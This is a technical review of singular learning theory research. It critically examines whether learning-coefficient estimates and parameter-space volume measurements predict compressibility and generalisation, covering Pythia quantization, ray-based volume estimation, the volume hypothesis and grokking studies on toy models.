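The experiments test whether λ̂ tracks compressibility anyway. Urdshals and colleagues used Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. All were trained on the same text in the same order, and their developers released many checkpoints from each run. The study covers steps 2,000 to 90,000 and omits later checkpoints because the original runs seemed unstable after that point.

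Their main method was quantization, which restricts every weight to a small set of evenly spaced values. They clipped the weights to a range around zero, then rounded each one to the nearest allowed value. For example, n_q = 16 gives 15 allowed values, zero and seven on each side. For each n_q, they searched for the range that gave the lowest loss. They recorded the *critical* n_q, the smallest one that raised the loss by no more than 0.5 nats per token. A rise of 0.5 nats cuts the geometric mean probability of the correct next token to about 61 per cent of its former value. They chose 0.5 because the loss curves bent sharply near it, and other thresholds gave curves of similar shape.

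They estimated the LLC at the same checkpoints with preconditioned SGLD, using nβ = 30 and γ = 300. Each estimate used four chains of 200 steps, or 100 steps for models with at least a billion parameters. One estimate for the largest model took about three and a half hours on an H200 graphics processor.

The critical n_q rose linearly with λ̂ over a large range of checkpoints. The linear fits had an R² of at least 0.98, but they excluded the checkpoints that departed from the line, so this figure applies only to the linear part of the run. The quantization method also failed at step 90,000 for the models with 14 million and 70 million parameters.

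They tried several other ways of compressing or disturbing the weights:

| Method | Result as λ̂ rose |
|---|---|
| Quantization, range chosen to minimise loss | Critical n_q rose linearly over many checkpoints |
| Quantization, range set by the largest weight | Critical n_q rose, but the linear fits were worse |
| Factorization of weight matrices | The model had to keep a larger share of its parameters, except late in training at 6.9 billion |
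| Noise proportional to each weight | The model mostly tolerated less noise |
| Noise of equal size on every weight | No simple relation |
| Removal of attention heads | Loss curves too irregular to give a critical value |

Factorization replaces a weight matrix with a product of smaller ones by dropping its smallest singular values. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, keeping 1,000 singular values cuts the number of parameters roughly in half. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the share of parameters that had to be kept levelled off late in training while λ̂ kept rising. Urdshals and colleagues suggest that the threshold may have been wrong for those checkpoints, whose loss curves bent at a rise of 1 to 1.5 nats instead of 0.5. The test has little range for the smallest models because most of their parameters are in the embedding matrices, which the method did not factorize.

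For the removal test, they deleted attention heads at random and retrained the rest for 1,000 steps at a tenth of the original learning rate. They think changes in the size of the weights during training complicated the result for equal-sized noise.

The linear relation does not confirm the formula for bits per weight. The formula makes log₂ n_q linear in λ, but the fits use n_q itself, and the two agree only over a narrow range. The formula also gives far too few bits when λ̂ is used for λ. At ε = 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so the formula gives λ/d bits per weight. The estimates were in the hundreds, and an estimate of 200 for 6.9 billion parameters would give about 0.00000003 bits per weight, while the coarsest grid the method allows has n_q = 4, or two bits. Either the omitted constant supplies nearly all of the bits or the true λ is vastly larger than λ̂. Urdshals and colleagues list unrealistic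 values for large networks among the problems with current estimates.

The two measurements also involve different increases in loss. At nβ = 30, an estimate of 200 means the loss rose by an average of 6.7 nats during sampling, about 13 times the rise the compression test allowed.

### Other explanations for the correlation

Both λ̂ and the critical n_q rose during training. In all but the three smallest models, λ̂ grew smoothly with the training step, and Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting the critical n_q against the step gives similar curves. Any other quantity that grew steadily over the same run would also correlate with compressibility. The correlation is good evidence that λ̂ isn't just sampling noise, which is useful because nobody knows the true λ of a transformer, but it doesn't show that λ̂ predicts compressibility better than the training step does.

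The learning rate is one possible common cause. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) quantized hundreds of checkpoints from open language models with up to 32 billion parameters. In SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, the damage from 4-bit quantization grew early on, stayed roughly constant for trillions of tokens while the learning rate was constant, and rose sharply when the learning rate began to fall. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues then trained their own 160-million-parameter models on 10 to 100 billion tokens, each ending with a similar reduction in the learning rate. The damage at the end was about the same regardless of the number of tokens.

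Earlier studies concluded that training on more data makes models harder to quantize. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues reproduced that trend when the learning rate fell along a cosine curve. When they instead held the rate constant and then decayed it briefly, the trend weakened in a 70-million-parameter model and disappeared in a 160-million-parameter model. The Pythia models were also trained with a cosine schedule, so the learning rate, the training step and the amount of data all changed together.

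Curvature could link the learning rate to both measurements. In Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues' runs, the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues was stable at a constant learning rate and rose abruptly when the rate fell, much as the quantization error did. In the quadratic formulas above, the damage from rounding is proportional to this sum, and so is λ̂ at low nβ. For a fixed range of weights, the critical n_q would then grow as the square root of λ̂, which can look linear over a short interval. The correlation would come from total curvature, whereas Urdshals and colleagues attribute compressibility mainly to degeneracy.

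Their test with equal-sized noise counts against the simplest version of this explanation. Such noise also raises a quadratic loss in proportion to the sum of the eigenvalues, so the tolerated noise should have fallen steadily as λ̂ rose, but it did not. The comparison is inexact because their preconditioned sampler moves different weights by different amounts, and a loss increase of several nats is well outside the quadratic range. They did not compare λ̂ with a Hessian measure as a predictor of compressibility.

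A sampler that travels too far from the trained weights can also make λ̂ reflect the trained model's loss. Ji and colleagues ran plain SGLD on all of Pythia-1B with a bracket-matching task. At the final checkpoint, sampling raised the average loss from 1.4 to 10.6 nats, so the sampled models could no longer do the task. If sampling always ends at about the same high loss, λ̂ is a constant minus nβ times the trained model's loss. Across all 154 checkpoints, this relation explained 86 and 92 per cent of the variance in λ̂ for two versions of the task. From step 2,000 onwards, where Urdshals and colleagues' data begin, it explained only 18 and 49 per cent. Ji and colleagues also used different settings, with nβ = 1.77 and no preconditioning, so the trained model's loss may account for part of the Pythia compression result but probably not all of it.

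Ji and colleagues' data also show how much a shared trend can contribute to a correlation. They compared sampling estimates for the model's components with how well a linear readout could recover the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket. The median rank correlation over training was 0.75, but it fell to 0.60 after they removed the time trend and to 0.05 when they compared only changes between adjacent checkpoints. Such changes are noisy, so the 0.05 does not rule out a relation, but a high correlation along a single run is weak evidence for one.

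A stronger test would use models that differ in compressibility but not in training time or loss. Experiments by Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues suggest that varying the learning rate could produce such models. They trained models with peak learning rates of 0.001 and 0.003, and at similar validation loss, the models with the higher rate degraded less when quantized. If λ̂ measures compressibility, it should be lower for those models.

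## Measuring the volume itself instead of its exponent

Two low-loss regions can have the same λ and very different sizes, because the volume V(ε) ~ cε^λ also depends on the constant c. Suppose a regular model with a million parameters has two minima, and the region around one is 1 per cent wider in every direction than the region around the other. Both have λ = 500,000, but the wider region has about 10^4,321 times the volume and takes 14,355 fewer bits to specify. At a tolerance of ε = 10^-6, λ would have to be about 720 lower to reduce the number of bits by the same amount. Scherlis and Belrose therefore estimate the volume directly.

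### From rays to a volume

Their method starts at the trained weights and works as follows.

1. Pick a random direction in parameter space.
2. Move the weights along it and find, by binary search, the distance r at which the network's behaviour has changed by a set amount.
3. Repeat for k directions and compute

V ≈ v_d · (r₁^d + … + r_k^d)/k

Here v_d is again the volume of the unit ball in d dimensions. If every ray had the same length, this would be the volume of a ball. In general, a narrow cone around each ray has a volume proportional to r^d, so averaging r^d over all directions and multiplying by v_d gives the volume of the region. The method counts only points that a straight line from the trained weights can reach without leaving the region, so it misses part of a curved valley.

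The ray method comes from *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, a 2020 workshop paper that defined the region by training loss. Scherlis and Belrose instead define it by divergence from the trained network's predictions. This divergence is zero at the trained weights even when they are not a minimum of the loss, so the method also works partway through training. Computing the divergence requires no labels. Scherlis and Belrose also weight each ray by the initialisation density, which turns the volume into a probability.

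### Why most rays give too small a volume

An ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions could have a half-width of 1 in 500 directions and 0.01 in the other 500. Its volume is v_d times the product of the half-widths, so the average of r^1,000 should be 10^−1,000, the same as for a ball of radius 0.1.

A random ray has about half its squared length in the narrow directions, so it leaves the ellipsoid early, at about r = 0.014, which gives r^1,000 ≈ 10^−1,850. The estimate from a typical ray is therefore too small by 850 orders of magnitude. Even the longest of a million random rays would typically reduce that error by only about 50 orders of magnitude. The rays that contribute most to the true average lie almost entirely in the wide directions and reach about r = 0.7, but the chance of drawing one is about one in 10^850.

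Scherlis and Belrose show that in general the typical squared radius is close to the harmonic mean of the squared half-widths, but the volume depends on their geometric mean, which is larger unless all the half-widths are equal.

Importance sampling reduces the error by choosing long directions more often and correcting for the extra choices. In the example, we can multiply each random direction's wide components by 10 and its narrow components by 0.1, then divide r^1,000 by s^1,000, where s is the length of the stretched vector. Every ray then gives exactly 10^−1,000, so one ray is enough.

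In a real network nobody knows the long directions, so Scherlis and Belrose guess them from curvature. They tested several ways of doing this on a network with 4,810 weights that classifies handwritten digits. The diagonal of the Hessian worked well, and so did the running average of squared gradients that Adam, a common optimiser, already stores. To their surprise, the full Hessian barely improved on plain random rays.

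They could rank these guesses without knowing the true volume, because the largest estimate is almost certainly the most accurate. The estimator is never negative and its expected value equals the region's true volume, so the chance that it exceeds that volume by m orders of magnitude is at most one in 10^m.

That argument applies to several estimates for one network. Estimates for two networks may rank them incorrectly, because they may underestimate the volumes by different amounts. For example, a ball of radius 0.05 in 1,000 dimensions gives 10^−1,301 on every ray. Typical rays would make the ball look far larger than the ellipsoid above, although it is about 300 orders of magnitude smaller. Scherlis and Belrose therefore report results both with and without importance sampling.

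### Poisoned networks and language-model checkpoints

To compare a network that generalises with one that does not, Scherlis and Belrose trained two copies of ConvNeXt Atto, an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters, on CIFAR-10. They trained one normally and "poisoned" the other by adding a loss term that encouraged poor performance on a separate set of images. The poisoned network still reached a low loss on the ordinary training images.

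They sent 1,000 rays from each network and measured the change in behaviour on 1,024 held-out images. The poisoned network had the smaller volume with and without importance sampling, and also when they used the ordinary training images, on which the two networks behave alike. So the method detected the difference without using the images that caused it.

The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training, probably because the extra term slowed its learning. Its volume fell below the other network's at about step 30,000, when its losses on the held-out and poisoned images also began to diverge strongly. Comparing volumes at different stages of learning can therefore lead to wrong predictions about which network will generalise.

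For the language model Pythia 31M, they measured behaviour on 20 passages totalling 10,926 tokens. The volume fell rapidly at the start of training and smoothly afterwards, as expected if the model was becoming more complex. As with λ̂ and compressibility, a steady trend along a single run is weak evidence.

Scherlis and Belrose also varied ε, the limit on the change in behaviour. For Pythia the volume grew roughly as ε^(d/2), as it would for a regular model, and for ConvNeXt it did so between 0.00001 and 0.01 nats. At one millionth of a nat, rounding errors prevented the binary search from converging. Estimated LLCs are far below d/2, and they attribute the difference to their use of divergence instead of training loss, or to the weighting by the initialisation distribution.

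The estimator itself could also produce this slope. Almost every random ray has some component along curved directions, so the divergence along it grows as r² near the trained weights. The radius at which it reaches ε is then proportional to √ε, and r^d is proportional to ε^(d/2), however many flat directions the network has. Only rays almost parallel to the flat directions would give a smaller exponent, and a sample of a few hundred or thousand rays would not contain any, so the measured slope is poor evidence about λ.

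### How log volume relates to the LLC

The ray method estimates log V at a stated tolerance, while the LLC is the limit of the slope of log V against log ε. Measuring the slope alone leaves c unknown. For Pythia 31M, c accounts for most of the estimated 1.2 billion bits at a tolerance of 0.01 nats, if the volume law holds at that tolerance. Since λ is at most d/2, or about 15.5 million, the factor ε^λ can account for only about 100 million of those bits. The estimated total is probably too high, but it would have to be several times too high for ε^λ to account for most of the bits.

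A large constant c matters for choosing between networks only if it differs between them, as it apparently did for the two ConvNeXt networks. Over the range where both volumes scaled as ε^(d/2), the measured difference between them was entirely in c.

In an online discussion of the method, one researcher suggested that local volume should give a kind of upper bound on the LLC at the same tolerance, in the sense that the exponent of a region of similar behaviour is always at least as large as the exponent of the region of similar loss. This is correct in the limit if the network fits its targets exactly and the loss is squared error. The excess loss on the training inputs then equals the change in behaviour on them, and checking behaviour on more inputs can only shrink the region.

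The exponent for the loss can differ from the exponent for the squared change in output if the network cannot reach its target. Suppose a one-weight network outputs w² and the target is −1. The best weight is w = 0, where the excess squared loss is 2w² + w⁴ and λ is 1/2. The squared change in output is only w⁴, which has exponent 1/4. Also, a smaller region at a finite tolerance does not necessarily have a steeper slope.

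The discussion then turned to why singular learning theory leaves out the constant. A defender of the exponent answered that dimension always dominates in the limit, and that with finite-precision weights a constant would have to be enormous to compensate. The reply was that with n examples the exponent has an advantage over the constant of only a factor of log n, which is about 14 for a million examples. A ball in 300 dimensions can outweigh one in 301 dimensions if its radius is large enough. The example of the two regular minima supports this reply, since a 1 per cent difference in width is small but has a large effect across a million directions.

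Sampling can recover the constant as well. Let φ be the initialisation density and K(w) the excess loss or divergence, and define

Z(β) = ∫ exp(−nβK(w)) φ(w) dw

This is roughly the probability of the settings within the tolerance that β sets. Differentiating it gives

d log Z / d log β = −λ̂

provided that the sampler uses φ in place of the usual pull towards the trained weights. At β = 0, Z is 1, so adding up λ̂ over all temperatures from there gives log Z. Physicists call this thermodynamic integration. Scherlis and Belrose propose it as a slower but possibly more accurate check on the rays. It needs chains that sample correctly at every temperature, and it also counts similar networks that no straight line reaches.

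### The volume hypothesis

Much of the interest in measuring volume comes from the *volume hypothesis*, which says that networks that generalise well fill much more of parameter space than networks that fit the training data equally well but generalise badly, and that this is the main reason training finds them. The architecture would then explain most of generalisation, and the optimiser would only have to reach a low loss without strongly favouring the rarer solutions.

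Scherlis and Belrose make this precise for two regions, A and B, with similarly low training loss:

log [P(A)/P(B)] = log [μ(A)/μ(B)] + log [D(A)/D(B)]

The probability P that training ends in a region is μ × D, where μ is the probability that a random initialisation lands there and D is the average factor by which training has raised the density of networks in it. If region A has 1,000 times the volume of region B, but training raises the density by a factor ten times larger in B, training still ends in A 100 times as often as in B.

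In the strongest version of the hypothesis, D depends only on the loss, so training amounts to sampling from the Bayesian posterior. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks and find it more plausible that the volume term is usually the larger of the two. Their ConvNeXt result fits that idea but doesn't test it directly, because A should include every network that generalises and they measured the volume around only one. Testing the hypothesis requires the total volumes of both good and bad solutions.

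### Finding networks by guessing

The most direct test is to draw weights at random until a network fits the training data. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) reported that networks found this way reached test accuracy comparable to networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The experiments used LeNet, a small image classifier, with more than 10,000 parameters, and between 2 and 32 training images from two classes.

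Such small datasets were unavoidable. If each guess had an even chance of being right on each image, fitting 32 images would take about four billion guesses. With 600 images and ten classes, it would take about 10^600 guesses.

The comparison also depended on grouping networks by their loss after normalising the weights. In the talk *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang acknowledged that without this grouping, SGD would perform much better, because most guessed networks have a higher loss.

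In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) traced the apparent equality to how Chiang and colleagues had initialised SGD. They produced 2,000 LeNets by SGD and 2,000 by guessing, using 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. With initial weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, average test accuracy was 83.6 per cent for SGD and 82.8 per cent for guessing. With a standard initialisation, SGD reached 96.3 per cent, while the accuracy of guessing did not change.

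This happens because large initial weights produce large outputs. Once such a network classifies every training image correctly, its loss is low and its gradients are tiny, so SGD almost stops. Guessing is unaffected because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network does not change its predicted class. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from guessed networks that already fitted the data, further training improved test accuracy in almost every case. With this little data, networks that generalize well fill only a small part of the volume that fits the training set, yet SGD finds them. This contradicts the volume hypothesis for tiny datasets but does not settle whether it holds for larger ones.

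### Comparing training with Bayesian sampling

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, had already studied a larger dataset without guessing. Their network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and learned to tell odd digits from even ones using 10,000 images. They trained it a million times and recorded which of the 2^100 possible labellings each trained network gave to 100 test images. They then drew a million labellings from a Gaussian process, which approximates the Bayesian posterior and becomes exact for infinitely wide networks.

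The average test error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for the Gaussian process. The two methods shared 913 labellings, which made up 97.70 per cent of the SGD runs and 99.96 per cent of the Gaussian process draws. For the shared labellings that occurred often, the two methods' frequencies usually agreed to within a factor of ten. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the architecture is the main source of generalisation and that the optimiser and its settings have smaller effects.

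This is indirect evidence for the volume hypothesis at a more realistic dataset size. Nobody sampled the weights of the finite network, and an infinitely wide network may generalise differently. The agreement also concerns 100 images, of which a typical network misclassified only one or two. Mingard and colleagues found that the frequency of a labelling was close to the product of the separate chances of getting each image right or wrong. Much of the agreement may therefore arise because both methods tend to misclassify the same few images.

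### Counting networks instead of drawing them

*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used methods from molecular simulation to estimate how much volume belongs to each level of test performance on four tasks. At low training loss, the level with the most volume generally matched or beat the test performance of networks trained with SGD, though the advantage faded in wide networks.

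Training may not reach good solutions even when they occupy more volume. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, by the same group, studies grokking, in which a network begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. The advantage of large-volume solutions was even greater in that setting, but gradient-based optimisers could get trapped in solutions that did not generalise.

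In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) tried to reconcile Yang and colleagues' results with those of Peleg and Hein. They suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. Their networks had between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either −1 or 1, so the volume of a set of networks is the number of networks in it.

They estimated these numbers with the Wang–Landau algorithm, which takes a random walk through the possible weights and keeps a running count g for each combination of training and test accuracy. A proposed move is accepted with probability g(old)/g(new), or always if that ratio exceeds one, and each step multiplies the count for the current combination by a factor greater than one. This pushes the walk away from common combinations and towards rare ones. When the walk visits all combinations about equally often, g is proportional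 to the number of networks in each. The longest run took 645 hours.

Among networks that fit all the training data, the counts peaked sharply at one test accuracy, which random sampling would almost always give. The table compares it with the accuracy of trained networks for the smallest architecture, in per cent:

| Dataset | Training images | Random sampling | Full-batch gradient descent | SGD |
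|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |

The advantage of training mostly shrank as the dataset grew, which supports Pakman and colleagues' explanation. But training still had an advantage in all 36 comparisons across architectures, datasets and optimisers, and in several cases it grew slightly between 300 and 600 images.

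The conclusion also depends on how one measures the gap between random and trained networks. With 30 training images from MNIST, random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as those trained by full-batch gradient descent, and with 600 they made 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The experiment therefore shows that random networks improve greatly with more data, but not that they would catch up with trained ones. Pakman and colleagues also caution that networks with binary weights differ from ordinary ones.

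The effect of width is also unsettled. Wider networks generalised better under random sampling in Pakman and colleagues' experiments, but not in Peleg and Hein's. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) proved that random sampling generalises worse as width increases for products of matrices, a common simplified model of a network. They regard the question as open for wide and deep neural networks.

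### Smaller regions that generalise better

Networks in larger low-loss regions do not always generalise better, even when training tends to find those regions. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained networks on datasets of different sizes, then measured the volume of the region around each network using the training loss on the smallest dataset. They used 500 random rays per network and usually a loss limit of 0.1.

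Poisoned networks again had smaller volumes on MNIST and CIFAR-10, usually even when only about 3 per cent of the training set was wrongly labelled. But networks trained on additional correctly labelled data also had smaller volumes than those trained on the small dataset, and they generalised much better. Both kinds of solution fit the small dataset, but training on it finds the one with the larger volume, which generalises worse. This supports the idea that training favours solutions with larger volumes, but contradicts the older idea that flatter minima generalise better.

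Adding data almost always shrank the regions. Those around solutions that generalise badly shrank faster, so the regions around better solutions became relatively larger. On this account, volume helps to explain which solution training finds on a given dataset, but one can learn little about generalisation by comparing the volumes of networks trained on different amounts of data.

Modular addition and a task of separating two spirals were exceptions, because training on them sometimes found smaller regions than the ones from larger datasets. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small regions with similar test performance could together take up more volume than one large region. Their method cannot check this because it measures one region at a time.

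They also averaged their rays without the importance sampling described above. They argue that the differences between networks were larger than the errors, and they found the same trends with as few as 50 rays. That agreement is only mildly reassuring, because in the 1,000-dimensional ellipsoid, 50 rays and 500 rays would also give similar answers, both wrong by more than 800 orders of magnitude.

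## Records of training in small models

In a small enough network, researchers can work out the structure of each solution, and sometimes its exact exponent, then check whether λ̂ follows that structure during training. They have done this mainly with an autoencoder whose solutions are regular polygons and with networks that learn modular addition.

### The toy model of superposition

The practice of recording λ̂ throughout training goes back to Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions to hold them. Their main network compresses six inputs into two numbers and then tries to reconstruct all six:

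f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a 2 × 6 matrix and b contains six biases, so the network has 18 parameters. In each example only one input is nonzero, with a random value between 0 and 1. Each column of W represents one input as an arrow in the plane. When input i is nonzero, output j receives a signal proportional to the dot product of arrows i and j, so arrows pointing in similar directions interfere. A negative bias suppresses weak interference but also makes the correct output less accurate.

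Chen and colleagues proved that several regular polygons are critical points of the loss, where its slope is zero. In the square, four arrows at right angles reproduce four inputs perfectly, and the network ignores the other two. The pentagon and hexagon represent more inputs, but less exactly. In some variants, the output for an ignored input is always that input's average value, 1/12, which lowers the loss slightly.

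| Solution | Loss | Exact λ | λ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.111 | not known | 5.3 |
| Square, one fixed output | 0.104 | not known | 5.8 |
| Pentagon | 0.069 | 7 | 7.7 |
| Pentagon, one fixed output | 0.062 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| Hexagon | 0.048 | 8.5 | 9.0 |

The exact exponents come from counting free directions, along which the loss doesn't change. Every solution has one, which is rotating all the arrows together. In the pentagon, the ignored input adds three more, because its bias can take any negative value and its arrow can be any sufficiently short vector. That leaves 14 constrained directions, so λ = 7. In the hexagon only the rotation is free, so λ = 17/2. Fixing the pentagon's ignored output also gives 17/2, because the unused arrow must then have zero length and its bias must be 1/12. The counting fails for the square, where the loss doesn't have well-defined second derivatives.

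The three estimates that can be checked are between 6 and 17 per cent too high, and two exceed the upper limit of d/2 = 9. To get even this close, Chen and colleagues chose the sampler's step size by hand for each group of solutions and discarded any chain in which more than 5 per cent of the samples had a lower loss than the starting point.

### Opposing steps of loss and λ̂

Chen and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 examples and started it near a square, because this made transitions easier to see. Transitions occurred in about a quarter of 30 runs. In these runs, the loss stayed on a plateau near a known solution, then dropped suddenly and settled on another plateau, and λ̂ jumped upwards at each drop. In one run, the network first represented three inputs and held two outputs fixed, with a loss of about 0.153. It then moved to the square with one fixed output, and then to the pentagon.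 The hand-tuned estimates for these three solutions are 4.1, 5.8 and 7.7.

The sampler had to use the same settings throughout training, because nobody could know in advance which solutions the network would visit. With those settings, λ̂ was negative at the most degenerate solutions, where the sampler escaped to a region of lower loss. The estimates were still in the correct order, but the height of the early steps in λ̂ partly reflects how easily the sampler escaped.

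The same solutions appear in the Bayesian posterior, where the free-energy formula predicts which one is most probable for a given number of examples. The hexagon's loss is 0.02055 lower than the pentagon's, and its λ is 1.5 higher. The prior also penalises the hexagon's larger weights, which adds 2.75 to its free energy. The hexagon should therefore become more probable than the pentagon at 601 examples. Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior for ten datasets at each size and found that the change occurred between 600 and 700 examples. At this scale, leaving out the prior term, a constant that the theory treats as negligible, would lower the prediction by a quarter, to about 445.

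Changes during training did not follow the posterior probabilities. No run went from the pentagon to the hexagon, although by the same formula, at 1,000 examples, the hexagon is about 1,700 times as probable as the pentagon. Some runs went from the pentagon to the version with a fixed output, which is about 30 times less probable than the plain pentagon at that dataset size.

Chen and colleagues propose a looser connection, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. It holds that for every transition in training, the posterior makes the same transition at some number of examples. They found this likely for most of the transitions they observed and could not decide for two. The hypothesis adds little when the loss falls and λ rises, because the free-energy formula already implies a transition in the posterior in that case. It also doesn't predict whether or when training will make the transition.

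### Memorising and generalising on modular addition

Modular addition is the standard task for studying grokking, or delayed generalisation. The solutions networks learn are built from waves of several frequencies and are fairly well understood. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that different architectures carry out the same abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem.

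Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023), in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, estimated the LLC of networks trained on addition modulo p for a range of primes p. For networks that generalised, λ̂ was very close to 8p. They also trained networks on a random commutative operation, which the networks could only memorise. Up to p = 25, λ̂ for these networks matched 0.8p², the number of training examples, apart from a constant offset. For larger p, the networks no longer fitted their data well and λ̂ no longer matched 0.8p². At p = 25, 8p is 200 and 0.8p², without the offset, is 500.

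The difference in scaling is expected if λ̂ measures complexity, because the precision that a rule for addition needs grows only in proportion to p, whereas a table of random answers has about p² entries. The absolute values are harder to interpret. Panickssery and Vaintrob expected an effective dimension of 4p for a network with a single circuit (one set of waves that solves the task) and describe their result as twice the prediction. But they define effective dimension as twice λ, so if the sampler returned ordinary values of λ̂, the result is four times the prediction. The match with 0.8p² may also be partly a coincidence, because a pair and its reverse share an answer. A network trained on a random 80 per cent of ordered pairs therefore has to memorise only about 0.48p² distinct answers.

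In one of Panickssery and Vaintrob's results, λ̂ behaves differently from a count based on the Hessian. At p = 53, different runs learned between four and seven circuits, but their λ̂ values were within about 10 per cent of each other. If a network needed all its circuits, the effective dimension should grow with their number, and if any one circuit was enough, a Hessian-based count should give zero. Panickssery and Vaintrob suggest that each circuit has its own surface of near-minima and that the trained network lies where these surfaces cross. Extra surfaces would then leave λ unchanged, as at the crossing in the loss a²b². They note that this explanation is too simple, because networks with several circuits have a much lower loss than it implies, and they expect the result to hold only for circuits of intermediate size.

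*Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* also tracked λ̂ during training. The sampler could move only at right angles to the gradient at its starting point, which was meant to stop it from drifting towards lower loss. The paper reports that λ̂ correlated closely with validation loss, although the sampler never used the validation data. In the LessWrong discussion, a reader couldn't find the start of generalisation in the λ̂ curve. The reader noted that λ̂ began to rise more steeply, but that falling training loss could explain this.

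### The basin-selection study

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* repeated the experiment with many more runs and a simpler network, which has no biases and whose hidden units square their inputs. The main setting used p = 53, 1,024 hidden units, 40 per cent of all pairs for training and 100 random seeds. λ̂ rose to a peak, then fell while training accuracy stayed the same and validation accuracy climbed sharply. The same pattern appeared with other primes, widths, learning rates and weight decays. In the paper's interpretation, the network moves from a complex, memorising region to a simpler, generalising one.

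The exact results in the same paper do not support that interpretation. Each hidden unit has 2p incoming and p outgoing weights. Doubling the incoming weights and dividing the outgoing ones by four changes nothing, so a unit contributes 3p − 1 directions that affect the output. If the K units contribute independently, the generalising solution has

λ = K(3p − 1)/2

For the memorising solution, the paper treats the incoming weights as frozen and counts only the outgoing ones, which puts λ between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, λ is 80,896 for the generalising solution and between about 2,800 and 27,100 for the memorising one. The formulas make the generalising solution more complex because they count different sets of weights. The paper points out that a trained network that used only some of its units would have a lower λ. However, it could use no more than 343 of its 1,024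 units to get below 27,100, and the measured λ̂ at the end of training grew in proportion to K even though networks of every width generalised.

The value of 80,896 is also impossible by the paper's own method of counting. Modular addition with p = 53 has only 2,809 inputs, each with 53 outputs, so at most 148,877 directions can affect the outputs, and λ can be at most about 74,400. Counting only the training examples lowers the limit to about 29,800. The experiments used nβ = 30, so an estimate near 80,000 would require the loss to rise by about 2,700 during sampling, but a network that always outputs zero has a loss below 1. The paper therefore tests only whether λ̂ grows linearly with p and with K, and finds that it does.

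*A Basin-Selection Perspective* also compared λ̂ with the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. The two curves were closely aligned until the end of the grokking phase, after which λ̂ kept falling to a plateau while the sum began to rise. The paper concludes that curvature is not a complete measure of complexity. That is true of the sum of the eigenvalues, but a purely quadratic loss can produce the same divergence. With the sampler settings used here, the quadratic formula for λ̂ has a damping constant of 5/30, or about 0.17. A hundred directions of curvature 0.1 then give λ̂ = 18.8 and a sum of 10, and ten directions of curvature 2 give λ̂ = 4.6 and a sum of 20. Curvature concentrating in fewer directions would therefore be enough to lower λ̂ and raise the sum.

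To measure how severe grokking was, the study averaged the gap between training and validation accuracy over a whole run, counting only runs that eventually reached 95 per cent validation accuracy. Higher learning rates reduced this gap and also lowered the peak of λ̂. The paper suggests, but does not derive, that higher learning rates steer training away from complex regions. A higher learning rate also covers the same path in fewer steps, which would shrink the average gap even without this steering. The lower peak is the more interesting result because covering the path in fewer steps would not obviously cause it.

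### Do free-energy differences predict waiting times?

If grokking is a move between two regions, the theory might also predict how long the move takes. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested a law modelled on the Arrhenius equation from chemistry. Under this law, the logarithm of the waiting time depends linearly on the difference in free energy between the memorising and generalising networks.

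Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, of which 168 grokked. The fitted line had a negative slope and a low R², and Lakkapragada counts the slope as consistent with the hypothesized law. As written, the law predicts a positive slope, so the result supports it only if the free energies are subtracted in the opposite order. Lakkapragada then trained 60 toy models of superposition and found a positive slope, but a cruder method of detecting transitions gave a negative one. Lakkapragada calls this second test inconclusive.

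Chemistry also gives a reason to expect little from a law of this form. The waiting time for a reaction depends on the height of the barrier it has to cross, which cannot be determined from the difference between start and end. Lakkapragada lists estimating the barrier as future work.

### λ̂ and the difficulty of the task

Lakkapragada also measured how λ̂ changes as a task gets harder. The clearest success was a linear network that multiplies two matrices, with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and r hidden units. The exact exponent is 100r − 0.5r². The fitted curve was 87.3r − 0.43r², which is about 13 per cent lower but has the right shape.

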